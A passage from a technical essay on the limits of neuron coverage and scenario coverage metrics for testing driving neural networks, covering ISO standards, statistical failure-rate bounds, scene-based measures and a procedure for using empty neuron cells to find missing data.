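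A missing driving scenario fits better under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, which covers systems that can be unsafe even when nothing has broken, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues found the preliminary 2019 version insufficient for highly automated driving because it focused on systems whose driver can take over. ISO published the full standard in 2022, so their criticism may not apply to it. They proposed measuring how well a network detects pedestrians at different distances, not how many neurons the tests activate.

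In December 2024, ISO published a document specifically about AI in vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It covers data completeness and the evidence needed for a safety argument, but does not go into detail about particular methods such as deep neural networks. The final draft has whole clauses on safety arguments, data sets and testing, but neuron coverage does not appear in any of their headings.

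*Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020), which gives general guidance on software testing, lists six coverage measures for neural networks: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. It does not list neuron k-activation. It includes combinatorial testing, the basis of k-projection coverage, separately among methods that don't use the system's internals.

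The document is a technical report, which can describe the state of the art without setting requirements. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, criticised it for not explaining how valid its coverage measures are for different kinds of input or network. The report is still in its first edition.

A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, assigns structure-based techniques to the testing of code units and notes that they address code-level elements "rather than the model as a whole" (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds separate levels for testing the data and the trained model, and has a clause on specialist coverage measures. Teams are supposed to choose tests based on the risks they have identified. A team that reports neuron k-activation would therefore have to explain which risk the metric addresses, and an uncovered neuron combination is not itself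 a risk to road users.

### What a score establishes

A neuron k-activation of 85 percent at k = 2 supports the claim that the data produced 85 percent of the on-off combinations of two neurons in the chosen layer of this trained network, at the chosen threshold. Arguing that the data are complete takes several more steps, and the recorded combinations contain no information about them.

Neuron k-activation does not measure whether the network's output was correct, because it depends only on the part of the network up to the measured layer. Replacing all the weights after that layer with random numbers would make the network's output useless but leave the score unchanged.

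Other items in the toolkit do examine the network's output. Cheng and colleagues added random noise to a picture of a traffic sign, and the network's confidence in the correct answer fell from 100 to 16.6 percent. In another example, a network chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. It has a fixed number of input slots for detected vehicles and must never choose an empty one. The toolkit can prove within seconds that the network never makes this error. The proof covers every input in the permitted range, including those nobody collected, but it does not rule out other kinds of error.

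The score also doesn't reflect how often a situation occurs, an objection Wiesbrock raised about tables of labelled conditions. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in 0.1 percent of dry scenes and 4 percent of snowy ones. In a region where snow makes up 1 percent of driving, it misses them in 0.14 percent of scenes overall. Where snow makes up 20 percent, it misses them in 0.88 percent, more than six times as many. The same network, tested on the same images, can have the same coverage score in both regions.

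Engineers also consider frequency when they rate hazards under ISO 26262. As Borg and colleagues explain, the rating combines the probability of exposure to a situation, the driver's ability to control it and the severity of the possible harm. The highest rating, D, brings the strictest development and testing requirements. A filled cell records none of these three factors, so a combination that occurs only on empty roads counts as much as one that occurs whenever a child steps off the kerb.

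In the tunnel project, the choice between two networks depended on how often different conditions occur, which a count of filled cells does not show. The detector was very sensitive to noise, so the developers trained two new versions. One coped better with snow and haze, and the other with noise from the camera hardware. Sahu and colleagues report that the developers chose the second version because hardware noise can affect cameras throughout a tunnel, while weather affects only those near its ends.

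The metrics also don't measure the order of events. In one video, a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and then steps out in front of the car. If the video is played backwards, the pedestrian leaves the road and disappears behind the van. A network that processes one image at a time produces the same activation patterns for both versions, so they fill the same cells, but only the original requires the car to brake at the end.

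Finally, neither a full neuron table nor a full table of labelled conditions rules out conditions that nobody listed. The example of the four photographs of dry roads showed this for the neuron table.

### How little one filled cell proves

Even if a cell did correspond to a driving situation and the network's output was correct, one image would say very little about the failure rate. Suppose the network fails in a fraction p of such situations. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p with 95 percent confidence, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a run of n passes would have a probability of only 5 percent:

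(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.00. The approximation works well once n reaches a few dozen:

| Independent tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

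After one successful test, the tester can only rule out failure rates above 95 percent. A network that fails in nine out of ten such situations would pass a single test one time in ten. If any of the n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises. With exactly one failure and a large n, it is about 4.7/n.

In the example of the six A9 motorway photographs, the table of operating conditions has 57 pair cells, and as few as nine photographs could fill it. To bound the failure rate at 0.1 percent for one cell, the team would need 2,995 independent tests in that cell without a failure. Weather and curvature have three values each, so they form nine cells, and no photograph can be in more than one of those nine. The team would therefore need at least 26,955 photographs to reach that bound in every cell.

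Even then, the 95 percent confidence applies to each cell separately. A cautious way to make all 57 bounds hold together with 95 percent confidence is to divide the permitted 5 percent error by 57, which raises the requirement to about 7,040 tests per cell, or more than 63,000 photographs. For a camera that takes ten images per second, a 0.1 percent failure rate still allows one failure every 100 seconds on average.

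The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which is often untrue of driving data. Si and colleagues give an example in which a detector finds a pedestrian in 90.2 percent of frames. If it needs to succeed in at least two of every three frames, and the frames are independent, it succeeds 97.3 percent of the time. But if a shadow hides the pedestrian in one frame, it probably does so in the next frame as well. If the detector always succeeds or fails in all three frames together, its success rate stays at 90.2 percent. Likewise, a thousand consecutive frames of one rainy bend may provide little more evidence than a single test.

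The tests must also be a random sample of the situations that the bound describes. Images that a solver altered to fill empty cells are not a random sample of what a car will meet in traffic, so passing them gives no bound on the failure rate there. If the tests are drawn only from spring driving, the bound does not apply to other seasons.

### Measures that describe the scene directly

Some newer measures describe the scene or the car's surroundings, which avoids the question of what neurons represent. S3C, which Woodlief and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns a camera image into a scene graph. The graph lists objects such as cars and lanes and the relations between them, such as which lane a car is in and which car is in front of another. Images with the same graph count as the same scene, and coverage grows when a new graph appears.

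PhysCov, which Hildebrandt and colleagues published in 2023, calculates the area that the car could physically reach from its current state, then summarises the shape of the free space and obstacles that the sensors detect there. It leaves out anything outside that area because it is less likely to affect what the car does next.

Scene graphs and PhysCov can classify the same moments differently. If a lorry is 40 metres ahead, a scene graph made only from the image is the same at 30 and at 100 km/h, but under PhysCov the lorry may be out of reach at the lower speed and within reach at the higher one. A lorry and a wall of the same shape in the same place have different scene graphs, but PhysCov may not distinguish them.

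For a fixed set of recordings, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | After retraining the driving network | A dry road and the same road with snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-projection coverage | combinations of labelled values | unchanged | differ if road surface is a listed condition |
| neuron k-activation | on-off combinations of neurons | can change | differ if a neuron in the layer changes state |
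| S3C | different scene graphs | unchanged | differ if the graph includes the road surface |
| PhysCov | different shapes of the reachable surroundings | unchanged | differ if snow changes the shapes or the reachable area in the calculation |

Scene graphs are clearly better than neuron cells for finding gaps, because an engineer can read a missing graph, for example one with a cyclist between two lorries, and have the scene recorded on the road or simulated. But the program that builds the graphs can make mistakes. If it fails to detect cyclists, S3C will miss them too, whatever the driving network does. PhysCov doesn't need names for objects, but it depends on the sensors and on how finely it describes shapes.

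Neither measure shows how often a scene occurs on the road or whether the car reacted to it correctly. A scene graph that appears once in the data can occur every day on the road. Both measures support a claim about variety in the surroundings better than neuron k-activation does, but a claim about failure rates still needs enough independent tests with known correct answers.

### Using empty neuron cells to look for data

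The most defensible role for neuron k-activation is as a way of choosing which unlabelled images people should look at. A car maker may have millions of images from its test cars and can label only a small fraction. The procedure could be:

1. The team lists its operating conditions, labels the training data and fills the gaps in the k-projection table. This is the evidence for the claim about scenarios in the data.
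2. It runs a large pool of unlabelled images through the trained network and notes which neuron cells the pool fills but the training data leaves empty.
3. People look at a sample of the images behind those cells, and at an equally large random sample from the same pool, without knowing which sample an image comes from.
4. If the images from the empty cells show an unlisted condition, the team adds it to the list and collects more examples.
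5. The team tests the network's output on new, independently collected driving data, with enough tests for each important situation to give a useful bound on the failure rate.

The random sample in step 3 makes the procedure worth defending. Suppose reviewers look at 300 images from each sample and find a car towing a trailer in 24 of the images from empty cells but in only one from the random sample. The neuron table has then led them to something they would probably have taken much longer to find by random inspection. If the numbers had been two and one, the team could drop the neuron table and use the time to try other ways of choosing images.

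Suppose the team had filled all 57 pair cells of the motorway table, but the labelled data contained no trailers. The team now adds a condition with two values, trailer and no trailer. The existing conditions have 12 values in total, so the table gains 24 cells and grows to 81. The old images fill only the 12 new cells without a trailer, so k-projection coverage falls from 100 to 85 percent. The fall is useful because the earlier score covered only a shorter list of conditions, which left out trailers.

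A minimum neuron coverage score for release would work against the search for missing scenarios, such as a trailer. Engineers could reach the minimum without finding any, by altering existing images, lowering the threshold for an active neuron or pruning neurons that never change state. *The Good and the Bad* (2022) reports an upper limit on the neuron coverage that test data from a restricted domain can achieve, so a team that uses only realistic driving images could miss a fixed target even if its data is good.

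Research on the reliability of such scores also gives little support for a target score. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) found that some neuron coverage metrics are useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is, but are not robust enough. The studies of failures on image classifiers and person detectors give no percentage above which a network is safe.

After release, a driving team can continue the search by using pattern monitoring to save images whose activation patterns are not in the recorded set. The same reviewers could then check these images for new conditions to add to the list. The network's confidence cannot replace pattern monitoring because it can be high even when a pattern is unrecorded. In the retinal project, Sahu and colleagues found a few images with unrecorded patterns, and the network had classified all of them with at least 92 percent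 confidence.

The search belongs in the safety argument as a record of work done, under the claim about data coverage. For the trailer example, the entry could read, "We compared 300 images from empty neuron cells with 300 random images, found one unlisted condition and collected data for it." An assessor can check each part of that entry and ask to see the images.
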